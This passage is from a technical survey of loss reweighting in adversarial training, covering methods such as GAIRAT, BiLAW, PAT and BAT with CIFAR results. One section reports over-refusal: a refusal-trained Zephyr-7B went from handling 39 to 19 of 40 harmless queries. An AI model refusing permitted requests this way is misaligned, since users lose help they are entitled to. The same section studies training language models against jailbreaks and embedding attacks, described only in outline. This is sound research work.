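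The improvement on the weakest classes is hard to trust because Sow and colleagues measured it only under PGD. GAIRAT gains 9 points on those classes under PGD, yet it is 4 points worse than ordinary training under AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack on the three weakest classes would have tested the central claim directly.

DONE's results are more favorable on other datasets. On SVHN, the two versions tested reached 48.3% and 49.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.3% for ordinary training and 39.4% for GAIRAT. On STL-10, which has far fewer but larger images, DONE gained 1 to 2 points over ordinary training. On German traffic signs, it was slightly behind, at 57.3% and 57.7% compared with 57.8%.

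Sow and colleagues also made CIFAR-10 unbalanced by keeping fewer images of some classes, which should favour DRO because ordinary training neglects the rare classes. Accuracy on the weakest three classes under PGD rose from 6.3% to between 15.8% and 17.2%, but GAIRAT reached 16.9%. Average accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.6% with ordinary training and between 38.7% and 40.1% with DONE.

The main comparisons don't include DONE with equal weights, so they can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the new attack and the fuller gradient. Cats, the most vulnerable class, received much larger weights than cars, the most robust one. Images with large weights often showed only part of the object or had a confusing background, such as a car behind a deer.

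### Learning the weights from validation data

DRO gives more weight to images with high losses whether or not that helps the model. BiLAW, a method by Holtz and colleagues, instead sets the weights with a small auxiliary network trained to improve robustness on held-out images.

The auxiliary network has one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input is a list of margins, one for each class: the probability of the correct class minus the probability of that class. This tells it which wrong class is the threat, information that a single margin leaves out. Each training step has three parts:

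1. Make a trial update of the classifier with the current weights.
2. Attack a batch of validation images, measure the trial classifier's average loss on them, and adjust the auxiliary network to lower it.
3. Return to the original classifier and make the real update with the new weights.

The training signal for an image's weight is the dot product of the gradient of that image's loss and the average loss gradient on the validation images. If the two gradients point in similar directions, an update on the image should also lower the validation loss, so its weight goes up. For example, with two parameters and an average validation gradient of (2, 1), an image with gradient (1, 2) gets a signal of 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. An image with gradient (−1, 1) gets a signal of −1, so its weight goes down.

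BiLAW uses unequal weights in training to do better at the ordinary, uniform task. Its validation loss counts every image equally, so it doesn't prepare the model for a selective attacker. Someone with a log of real attacks could use those attacks as the validation set and learn weights for them, which none of the fixed formulas allow.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a small six-layer network and a large WRN-32-10.

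| Method | Small, clean | Small, AutoAttack | Large, clean | Large, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AT) | 79.6% | 42.9% | 85.9% | 48.0% |
| GAIRAT | 79.0% | 40.7% | 84.7% | 43.4% |
| BiLAW | 80.4% | 45.3% | 87.4% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 78.9% | 51.7% | 83.1% | 52.1% |
| BiLAW-TRADES | 80.2% | 52.6% | 87.1% | 53.6% |

BiLAW gained 2.4 and 3.4 points over ordinary training under AutoAttack and also raised clean accuracy. In the same experiments, MAIL gained 4.0 points under AutoAttack on the large network but lost 2.3 on the small one. BiLAW-TRADES gained 0.9 and 1.5 points over TRADES. However, Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. They also used a second validation set to stop BiLAW's training early. Early stopping is known to help adversarial training, and it is unclear whether they used it for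 the baselines too.

Using the gradient product directly as the weight, without an auxiliary network, gave 40.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.9% for ordinary training. The signal from a single batch is probably too noisy to use directly. The auxiliary network smooths it because it must give similar weights to images with similar margins.

The learned weights were high for hard images, often ones the classifier got wrong. These included cats and birds in unusual poses, partly hidden objects and cluttered scenes. Low weights were more common for ships and cars. DONE's formula guarantees a similar result, but BiLAW could have given hard images low weights if that had lowered the validation loss, so its result is more informative. It supports giving hard images more weight on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show how much more, and the example images don't rule out that some of the hardest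 images got little weight.

Holtz and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the weighting network and maximizes the product of weight and loss, as Zeng and colleagues' training algorithm does. In this test, including the weight made the attack slightly weaker than plain PGD. The small network had 57.3% accuracy under the weighted attack and 56.2% under plain PGD.

### Weighted adversarial training of language models

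*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) uses KL weights when training models to refuse harmful requests. During training, an attack changes the embeddings of a harmful prompt to make a harmful answer more likely. The paper's method, WARDEN, keeps this attack and only replaces the plain average of the losses with a KL-weighted average.

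The weights are added to three existing methods. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to a refusal, and trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. CAPO compares the two answers with what the original model would have given, and does not train on ordinary conversations. MixAT also attacks the wording of the prompt.

WARDEN sets τ through what is called the dual of the opponent's problem. In place of a search over all possible weights, the dual has a single unknown:

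minimize over τ ≥ τ₀: (τ − τ₀) · ρ + τ · ln( (1/n) · Σ exp(L_i/τ) )

where ρ is the budget, n is now the number of prompts in the batch, and τ₀ is a small minimum that stops the exponents from growing without limit. The derivative with respect to τ is ρ minus the divergence of the current weights. The minimum is therefore where the opponent has spent the whole budget, or at τ₀ if the budget is too large to spend. One version of WARDEN finds this τ afresh for every batch by repeatedly halving an interval. Another learns τ slowly along with the model's parameters.

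Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested four models on 40 harmful requests, sent plainly, with human-written jailbreaks and with two automated attacks. The table gives the average attack success rate, followed by the score on 40 harmless queries.

| Model and base method | No weights | Learned τ | Recomputed τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1%, 97.5% | 38.6%, 95% | 20.6%, 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6%, 97.5% | 19.8%, 55% | 12.1%, 47.5% |
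| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0%, 100% | 5.6%, 95% | 5.8%, 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5%, 90% | 3.9%, 100% | 6.3%, 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6%, 97.5% | 7.8%, 97.5% | 6.5%, 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3%, 100% | 0.0%, 65% | 4.5%, 100% |

Recomputing τ succeeded most clearly for Mistral-7B with CAPO, where it halved the attack success rate. The rate fell for all four attacks, and scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same or rose slightly.

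Attack success rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that refuses every query has an attack success rate of zero. With CAPO, Zephyr-7B's rate also fell by nearly half, but the model went from handling 39 of the 40 harmless queries to handling 19. Its scores on the knowledge and reasoning tests fell by only about 2 points, so the problem would not have been apparent from those tests. Llama-3-8B with a learned τ had the same problem, though less severely.

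The other changes are mostly small, and with 40 requests, a single request changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 points. Retraining can matter as much as weighting. For Llama-3-8B, the publicly released CAT model had a success rate of 1.3%, but Zhang, Birrell and colleagues got 6.3% when they retrained it with the public code. This 5-point difference involved no weights and is larger than most of the gains for CAT. The MixAT models were already so robust that there was little room for improvement. With weights, the success rate fell from 1.3% to zero for Zephyr-7B and from 3.1% to 1.3% for Llama-3-8B.

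In the Mistral-7B experiments with CAPO, the results also depended heavily on the strength of the weights. With τ fixed at about 5, the attack success rate was 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% without weights. With τ recomputed and the budget varied, the rate was lowest at a budget of about 0.1 and rose again with larger budgets. A budget of 0.1 is small. If half the examples in a batch were equally hard and the rest equally easy, it would let the opponent raise the hard half's share of the weight from 50% to 72%. In the three-image example, DONE's final τ of 0.1 produces a divergence of about 1.1, eleven times that budget.

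The best budget also varied between models and base methods, from 0.05 to 0.8 in the published settings. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues chose each budget by how well it balanced robustness and usefulness on validation data. They acknowledge that weighting hard examples can't guarantee protection against attacks very different from those in training.

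## The case for giving hard examples less weight

Most of the weights discussed so far rise with an image's vulnerability. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues use the same importance-weighting identity to derive weights that fall as the loss rises. The derivation is correct, but their experiments hardly test it, because the weights they use differ by less than 1%. Better evidence against emphasizing hard images comes from experiments that remove them or train less on their altered versions.

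### Random noise as the target

Probabilistic adversarial training (PAT) aims for a high chance of a correct answer when random noise alters an image, instead of a correct answer on the worst altered version. Let u be an altered version of the clean image x, and L(u) the model's loss on it. The method uses two distributions around x:

noise: p(u) ∝ exp(−a · ‖u − x‖²)

attack: p_att(u) ∝ exp(−a · ‖u − x‖²) · exp(c · L(u))

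The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". The noise distribution is a Gaussian centred on the clean image. The attack distribution favours noise that raises the loss, and c sets how strongly it does so.

Training draws samples from the attack distribution, but the target is the noise distribution. In the importance weight, everything cancels except

w(u) ∝ exp(−c · L(u))

For example, suppose noise gives an image a loss of 0.1 nine times out of ten and a loss of 2 otherwise, so the average loss is 0.29. With c = 2, 83% of the attack's samples have the higher loss, and their unweighted average across both losses is 1.68. Weights of 0.82 for the low loss and 0.018 for the high one bring the weighted average back to 0.29.

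Zhang and colleagues prove the same for gradients. If u_1 to u_B are independent samples from the attack distribution around one image, then as B grows,

Σ exp(−c · L(u_i)) · ∇L(u_i) / Σ exp(−c · L(u_i)) → E_noise [ ∇L(u) ]

The unknown constant in the weights appears in both sums, so it cancels.

A low average loss under noise also limits how often the model makes mistakes. When the model misclassifies an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The chance of a mistake is then at most the average loss divided by 0.69, or 42% in the example. Zhang and colleagues state essentially the same bound in terms of a KL divergence.

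### The sign depends on the target

Zeng and colleagues start from a dataset in which every image counts equally and want to estimate the loss under an attacker who prefers vulnerable images, so their weights have to rise with vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues want to estimate the loss under random noise, but their samples come from an attack that has already pushed them towards high losses, so they have to give high-loss samples less weight. Both use the same importance-weighting identity, which doesn't determine whether hard examples deserve more weight in general.

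Also, the margin correction weights images relative to one another, while the correction in the PAT theorem weights altered versions of a single image. If someone picked vulnerable images and then added random noise to them, the correct weights would be higher for vulnerable images than for safe ones and, within each image, lower for harmful noise than for harmless noise.

### One altered version per image

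Generating many altered versions of every image takes too much computation, so the practical algorithm generates one per image and normalizes the weights across the batch. Each altered image is then weighted relative to altered versions of other images, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Suppose c = 2 and a batch has one safe image with a loss of 0.1 under any noise and one vulnerable image with a loss of 2. With many versions of each image and separate normalization for each, the two images would have equal total weight. With one version of each and normalization across the batch, the vulnerable image gets only 2% of the weight. The exact formula would prevent this by multiplying each weight by the average of exp(c · L) under noise, which is larger for vulnerable images, but that average takes too much compute to calculate during training.

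Zhang and colleagues leave this factor out and replace c with a much smaller number, β, to keep the weights of hard images from falling close to zero. Their appendix gives β = 0.001 and c = 0.42 for the experiments. At that β, an image with a loss of 0 has a weight of 1, and an image with a loss of 5 has a weight of exp(−0.005) = 0.995.

The appendix also works out what this version optimizes. Besides giving slightly less weight to vulnerable images, it replaces the noise target with a distribution proportional to

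exp(−a · ‖u − x‖²) · exp((c − β) · L(u))

Setting β to c would give random noise, and setting it to 0 would give the unweighted attack distribution. With the published values, c − β is 0.419, so the weights move the distribution about 0.2% of the way from the attack to random noise.

The algorithm doesn't even sample from its stated attack distribution. It uses Langevin dynamics, which alternates gradient steps with random noise. For the published step size of 0.3, the standard formula requires noise with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.3) = 0.77 at every step, but the experiments use 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure is close to an ordinary search for an image with a high loss and a small distance from the original. Adding more noise wouldn't be a sensible fix. With the published a = 0.3, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 1.3, while pixel values only run from 0 to 1,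 so exact samples would look like static.

### Results under noise and under PGD

Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy under noise with 100 random perturbations per image. They evidently count only images that the model classifies correctly without noise, because a CIFAR-100 model with 53.5% clean accuracy scores 90.8% on this measure.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PAT scored 80.62% at a noise scale of 0.2, compared with 77.03% for PGD training. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, so the choice of images doesn't explain the gain. At a noise scale of 0.1, the gain was only 0.3 points. Under the PGD attack, PAT's accuracy was much lower, at 32.53% compared with 45.80% for PGD training.

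PAT's lower PGD accuracy must come from the way it generates its training examples, because PAT without weights scored 32.15% under PGD, slightly less than with them. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the lower accuracy to the weights, which reduce the influence of extreme adversarial examples.

The table shows accuracy at a noise scale of 0.2, with and without the weights.

| Dataset and network | PGD | PGD, weighted | PAT, unweighted | PAT |
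|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.03% | 75.97% | 79.81% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 79.98% | 80.62% | 79.25% | 82.19% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.90% | 47.92% | 59.83% | 59.78% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 58.99% | 62.21% | 63.98% | 67.12% |

Adding the weights to PGD training helped in three settings and hurt in one. Adding them to PAT gained about 3 points on the larger network but almost nothing on the smaller one. Weights that differ by half a percent seem unlikely to produce a 3-point change, and the appendix mentions no repeated runs or seeds. The comparison therefore can't separate their effect from ordinary variation between training runs.

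Training with the one-step fast gradient sign method shows how large that variation can be. The larger network's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 0.00% without the weights and 42.63% with them. One-step training is known to collapse suddenly in some runs, so the most likely explanation is that only the unweighted run collapsed.

Stronger weights wouldn't necessarily help. With exact weights and exact sampling, PAT would follow the same average gradient as training directly on images with random noise, which needs no attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from a partly overlapping group, tested this simpler method on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise scored 99.1% under noise of radius 0.03 and 70.5% under radius 0.12. PGD training scored 99.6% and 94.9%, even though it doesn't target random noise.

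However, the ranking at small radii depends on whether one counts images that the model gets wrong without noise. *PRBench* also leaves these out, and clean accuracy was 94.2% for noise training but 83.8% for PGD training. Multiplying each model's clean accuracy by its accuracy under noise on the remaining images gives the share of all test images that it gets right both with and without noise. At a radius of 0.03, this share is 93% for noise training and 84% for PGD training. At 0.12, it is 66% and 80%. Noise training is therefore better for weak noise and PGD training for strong noise.

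### Atypical images

The case for less weight doesn't depend on random noise. Some training images may reduce robustness against ordinary attacks too.

Xu, Liu and colleagues studied images that are unusual for their class in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021). They call a training image atypical if leaving it out of training lowers a model's chance of classifying it correctly by more than 15 percentage points. A model that needs to see an image to classify it correctly has probably memorized it. About 40% of the training images in CIFAR-100 are atypical by this definition.

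In one experiment, ResNet-18 models were adversarially trained on the typical images plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones, then tested on typical images. At the end of training, the model trained without atypical images had 92% clean accuracy and 52% accuracy under PGD attack. The model trained with all of them had 85% and 44%. Adding the atypical images made the model worse on typical ones, which didn't happen with ordinary training on clean images.

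They attribute this to atypical images that resemble another class. For example, one CIFAR-100 image labeled "plate" looks very much like an apple, and a model that learns to label similar images as plates will confuse the two classes.

Their method, benign adversarial training (BAT), gives such images less weight. If an image is atypical and the model misclassifies its altered version, the weight is

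w = exp(−α · q)

where q is the model's highest probability for a wrong class. All other images have a weight of 1. With α = 1, the weight can't fall below 0.37, so even the most misleading image keeps some influence. BAT also adds a loss that keeps the features of different classes apart. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

| Method | All, clean | All, PGD | Typical, PGD | Atypical, clean | Atypical, PGD |
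|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, most robust checkpoint | 56.9% | 27.4% | 59.0% | 29.5% | 7.7% |
| Ordinary, best clean checkpoint | 57.8% | 21.9% | 51.0% | 40.1% | 8.3% |
| GAIRAT | 58.2% | 27.8% | 60.7% | 31.6% | 8.2% |
| BAT, α = 1 | 59.5% | 27.3% | 58.8% | 36.3% | 8.7% |

BAT improves clean accuracy by 2.6 points over the most robust ordinary checkpoint without improving robustness. The first two rows also suggest that much of the harm comes late in training. A model trained with every atypical image and stopped at the right time reaches 59.0% accuracy on typical images under PGD, whereas the model trained without them ended at 52%.

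In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) found the same timing on CIFAR-10. They ranked the training images by average adversarial loss and tracked each tenth separately. The model fitted the easy images first. Later, as the loss on the hardest images began to fall quickly, the error on test images under attack rose. When they trained on only 10,000 images, the easiest images didn't cause overfitting, a random selection did, and PGD training failed on the hardest.

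Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or mislabeled. But when Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and added harder ones, the extra data helped if they stopped training early.

### Removing the hardest fifth

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed hard images from the full CIFAR-10 training set. They ranked images by how often the model had misclassified them during training, and measured robustness with a strong adaptive version of AutoAttack.

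| Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the examples raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing more than a fifth reduced the gain in robustness, as did using smaller perturbation limits.

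Two further experiments support the view that the model memorizes these images instead of learning from them. When Lee and colleagues trained on all the images, the model eventually reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest, but when they left those images out, its robust accuracy on them was about 0%. In the second experiment, giving those 5,000 images random labels hardly changed robust test accuracy, whereas giving the 5,000 easiest images random labels lowered it.

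Lee and colleagues propose softening labels rather than removing hard examples, because the best cut-off for removal depends on the dataset and the perturbation limit. In ordinary training, the target for a cat picture is a probability of 1 for "cat". Their method lowers this target in proportion to the image's difficulty and spreads the difference over the other classes, which weakens the push to memorize hard images. On CIFAR-10 this gave 54.03% robust accuracy and 87.13% clean accuracy, a 2.2-point gain in robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Softening all labels equally, by the same amount on average, gave only 51.99% robust accuracy, which suggests that the link to difficulty matters. With TRADES, the method improved robust accuracy from 54.08% to 55.19%.

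Softer labels differ from smaller weights because they change what the model should predict as well as how strongly it learns. The results still support reducing the influence of hard images, and they were measured under a much stronger attack than the PGD attack used to test BAT.

### Images that are already misclassified

If the model already misclassifies a clean image, PGD makes the image harder than it needs to be, because raising the loss moves it further into the wrong class.

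Suppose inputs are single numbers, and a model answers "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" above it. The model classifies a cat at 0.45 correctly, but an attack with a limit of 0.1 can move it to 0.55, across the boundary. A cat at 0.6 is already misclassified, and the same attack moves it to 0.7. To classify the attacked version of this second cat correctly, the model has to shift its boundary twice as far as the clean input requires, which may put many dogs on the wrong side. A flexible network can instead bend its boundary around that one example, but this kind of memorization generalizes badly.

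One remedy is to attack the model's predicted label instead of the true one when the clean image is misclassified. PGD then lowers the model's confidence in "dog" and moves the second cat back to 0.5. The altered image is no longer adversarial, but it still teaches the model which way the boundary should move. This remedy changes the input, not the weight. However, weights such as MAIL-AT's amplify the problem because they are largest for the images that ordinary PGD has pushed deepest into the wrong class.

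### Less robustness training for hard images

If an image has a single loss weight, lowering it reduces everything the model learns from that image. In *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, Ge, Li and colleagues separated clean learning from robustness learning. They used TRADES on CIFAR-10 because TRADES has separate weights for the clean loss and the robustness penalty.

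They ranked training images by a running average of the probability the model gave the correct class under attack. The normal weights were 1 for the clean loss and 6 for the penalty. After epoch 50, they changed one of these weights at a time for either the hardest or the easiest 30% of images and kept the normal weights for all other images.

- Halving the clean-loss weight on hard images reduced overfitting but cost a lot of clean accuracy. Raising it to 1.5 did the reverse.
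- Changing the clean-loss weight on easy images had little effect.
- Lowering the penalty on hard images gained more clean accuracy, for a smaller loss of robustness, than lowering it on easy ones.
- Raising the penalty on easy images gained more robustness, for a smaller loss of clean accuracy, than raising it on hard ones.

Ge and colleagues keep the clean loss equal for all images and increase the penalty steadily from the hardest image to the easiest. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD than TRADES with a fixed penalty. The results are averages over three seeds.

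MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES do the opposite, penalizing hard images more, and they also beat plain TRADES. Ge and colleagues' comparison is fairer in one respect, because they also varied the penalty in plain TRADES. A stronger overall penalty therefore can't explain their gain, though it might explain the gains of the other two methods. But their trade-off curves use only PGD, while MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES gained under AutoAttack. Testing both kinds of weights at several penalty strengths under AutoAttack would show which direction is better.

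Ge and colleagues use AutoAttack to test one-step training in which hard images get smaller perturbations instead of a smaller penalty. With GradAlign on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 75.96% to 76.50% and robust accuracy from 38.41% to 40.58%. With the simpler FastAT, clean accuracy rose from 76.13% to 89.22%, but robust accuracy fell from 38.94% to 37.27%. Smaller perturbations for every image might also raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, so the GradAlign result is better evidence for treating hard images differently.

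### What happens to rare cases

The main objection to giving hard examples less weight is that a hard image may be a correctly labelled picture of something rare. Xu and colleagues note that atypical images are statistically indistinguishable from mislabelled ones, so a rule that removes bad labels will also remove unusual images with correct labels. They also criticize early stopping because it tends to ignore atypical images altogether.

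The drawback is mostly lower clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 results, the most robust ordinary checkpoint correctly classified only 29.5% of atypical test images without an attack, compared with 40.1% for the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy and 36.3% for BAT, which uses milder weights. For a system that rarely faces attacks but often sees unusual inputs, losing more than 10 points on those inputs could outweigh the robustness gained elsewhere.

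There is much less robustness to lose on atypical images. Accuracy on them under PGD was between 7.7% and 8.7% in all four rows of the table, including GAIRAT, which gives vulnerable images far more weight. An attacker who can choose the image would succeed on most of these whether training gave them more weight or less. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training set contains too few similar images for robustness on them to generalize. If so, protecting rare cases requires more examples of them rather than larger weights.

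## When weights change what a large network learns

Importance weights correct the average loss of a fixed model. Training then changes the model to lower that average. A network that can fit every training example can lower the loss on all of them at once, without trading one off against another, so the weights may have little influence on what it learns.

### Logistic regression on separable data

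Logistic regression is the simplest case. It computes a score θ · x + b for each input x and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the score's sign. Let m be the score multiplied by the correct label, so m is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), which is close to exp(−m) when m is large.

If some boundary separates the two classes perfectly, doubling θ and b doubles every m and lowers every loss. Training therefore never reaches a minimum, and the parameters keep growing. As they grow, a weight w makes less and less difference, because

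w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 100 has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from m, which matters a lot when m is 5 but hardly at all when m is 500.

Suppose a training set has one negative example at −1 and one positive example at 1, and the positive one has 100 times the weight. For a given slope θ, the best boundary is at about −ln(100)/(2θ), which is −0.23 when θ is 10 and −0.023 when θ is 100. As θ grows, the boundary approaches 0, where it would be without weights. This is the max-margin boundary, the one with the widest gap to the nearest examples on both sides. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that a weight of 3 is equivalent to including an example three times, and copies don't move the max-margin boundary.

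Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved how fast this happens for a linear model with an exponential loss. After t steps of gradient descent, the difference between the direction of θ and the max-margin direction is at most of the order of

(ln n + KL(p* ‖ w) + M) / (γ* · ln t)

Here n is the number of examples, w the normalized weights, M a limit on how uneven they are, and γ* the largest achievable margin. The distribution p* describes how much each example determines the max-margin boundary, and is concentrated on the examples nearest that boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training converges but not which boundary it converges to. Convergence is very slow in any case, since halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

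Holtz and colleagues justify boundary weighting partly by the conclusion that good weights are large near the decision boundary and small far from it. Xu, Ye and Ruan do suggest such weights, but their theorem supports using them only to reach the same boundary sooner.

### Deep networks trained for a long time

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave like this. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each, using 17 class weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the networks favoured the class with more weight. After 1,000 epochs, the share of test images they classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

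The networks also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% agreement between runs that differed only in their random start. The 82% figure uses a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which removes some randomness. Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't restore the effect of weighting, because the network could still fit all of them.

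The effect of the importance weights faded slowly when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases. Networks with extreme weights needed more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. The weights may therefore still matter at the end of a training run of ordinary length.

DRO and the margin-based schemes use weights that change during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to such weights, provided they settle at positive values. In their argument for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples, every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the weights are. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so every weighting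 that reaches zero training error ends at the same parameters. They proved a similar result for very wide networks. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) likewise finds that positive weights leave the limiting max-margin problem unchanged for one class of nonlinear networks, though they may affect which of several equally good solutions training reaches.

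### When the weights do matter

Stopping early is the simplest way to keep the effect of the weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common classes by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, training with or without weights eventually reaches the same solution, and the weights only change the order in which the model learns.

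Regularization can also preserve the effect of importance weights. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, stops them from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Importance weights also had some effect in a residual network with batch normalization, but not after Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization. Zhai and colleagues proved that, for very wide networks, an L2 penalty makes a real difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. They also cite tests on real applications in which reweighting methods gave no significant improvement even with early stopping.

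Importance weights lose their effect because exp(−m) shrinks so quickly that a small change in m cancels any constant factor. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues instead used a loss that falls like 1/m, which lets the weights keep their effect. In the two-point example, this loss puts the boundary at −0.82 whether θ is 10 or 100. They also trained weighted networks past the point of 100% training accuracy on an unbalanced set of cat and dog images and on a set of celebrity photographs. Networks with this kind of loss did better than those with cross-entropy, by up to 9 percentage points. Raising the weights to a power above 1 helped further, so the unbiased importance weight was not the best one to train with.

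Weights also have a lasting effect if the model can't separate the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this for retraining only a network's last layer, where the number of parameters is often smaller than the number of examples. For a simple model with two Gaussian classes and squared loss, they derived the weight on the rare class that equalizes the two error rates:

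π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ / (2π₊ − δ)

π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the rare and common class, and δ is the number of features per example. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual importance weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. With one feature for every five examples, the formula gives 7. Once δ reaches 0.4, no finite weight is enough.

### The capacity argument

None of these results concerns adversarial training, which creates new inputs at every step. Copying an image's box doesn't move the widest gap between boxes, so the argument about copies should still apply if the network can classify every point in every box correctly, which it may not be able to do.

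*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* argues that even a large network usually can't fit all the adversarially altered training images. In one experiment, networks of several sizes, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They can fit the clean training images completely, but they still misclassified some of the altered ones. Adding many more parameters reduced this error only modestly. In another experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained with limits from 1/255 to 16/255. Its error on altered training images rose steeply with the limit, and at 16/255 it did not even fit all the clean images.

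This is a good reason to expect weights to matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, but it is weaker evidence that the networks lack capacity. The runs lasted only 100 epochs and used weight decay, a form of L2 penalty, so the networks might have fitted more with longer training. Lee and colleagues' network eventually fitted even the hardest training images.

The paper concludes that the network should use its capacity on images near the boundary, but that doesn't follow even if capacity is scarce. Hard images presumably take the most capacity to fit, so one could equally conclude that it's better not to fit some of them. Removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 did raise robust accuracy, as the previous section described.

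In practice, GAIRAT's weights clearly affect the result, so its large loss of accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be explained by the weights having no effect. GAIRAT trains its networks for a limited time with weight decay, and by the formula of Kanai and colleagues, an image with the smallest weight would need about 20,000 times as many steps as one with the largest to reach the same margin.

### Robust overfitting

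In adversarial training, accuracy on altered training images often keeps rising after accuracy on altered test images starts to fall. Holtz and colleagues credit Rice and colleagues with identifying this effect, called robust overfitting, and with proposing early stopping as a remedy.

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) argues that images that withstand every PGD step come to outweigh the few vulnerable ones in training, because their number jumps when the learning rate drops at epoch 30. A ResNet-18 that switched to GAIRAT's weights at epoch 31 had higher error under 20-step PGD on the training images than one given ordinary adversarial training, but lower error on the test images. The advantage on test images appeared with four different learning-rate schedules.

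But the benefit depends on the attack. The paper reports accuracy for the larger WRN-32-10 at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. The longer attack is the one from the section on stronger attacks.

| Training and attack | Best checkpoint | End of training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 steps | 51.96% | 46.73% | 5.23 points |
| GAIRAT, 20 steps | 57.81% | 53.76% | 4.05 points |
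| Ordinary, longer attack | 51.28% | 46.08% | 5.20 points |
| GAIRAT, longer attack | 55.61% | 50.32% | 5.29 points |

Under the longer attack, GAIRAT loses as much accuracy late in training as the ordinary method. Its lead at the end of training also disappears under Hitaj and colleagues' rescaled attack.

Later work also contradicts the explanation. Liu and colleagues linked overfitting to the hardest images, not the easiest, so extra weight on hard images should, if anything, make overfitting worse. The capacity argument also fits poorly with overfitting, in which a network fits its altered training images too well. In the GAIRAT experiments, a small convolutional network overfitted less than the larger ResNet-18.

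### Effective sample size

When weights do influence training, uneven ones make the data count for less. Suppose the losses of n examples are independent and all have variance σ². Their weighted average, Σ w_i · L_i / Σ w_i, then has variance

σ² · Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)²

An unweighted average of k examples has variance σ²/k. The two are equal when k is

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

which is the rule of thumb used earlier for the effective sample size, and the reason why weights of 0.20, 0.82 and 2.72 make three images count as about 1.7. The rule is rough for adversarial training, where the images with the largest weights probably also have the most variable losses.

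GAIRAT's weights reduce the effective batch size in the same way. If the network misclassifies a quarter of a 128-image batch before any attack and classifies the rest correctly through all ten PGD steps, the effective batch size falls to about 32.

The same quantity appears in a bound that Xu, Ye and Ruan proved on the error of a network under the target distribution. One term is proportional to

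√(χ² + 1) / √n

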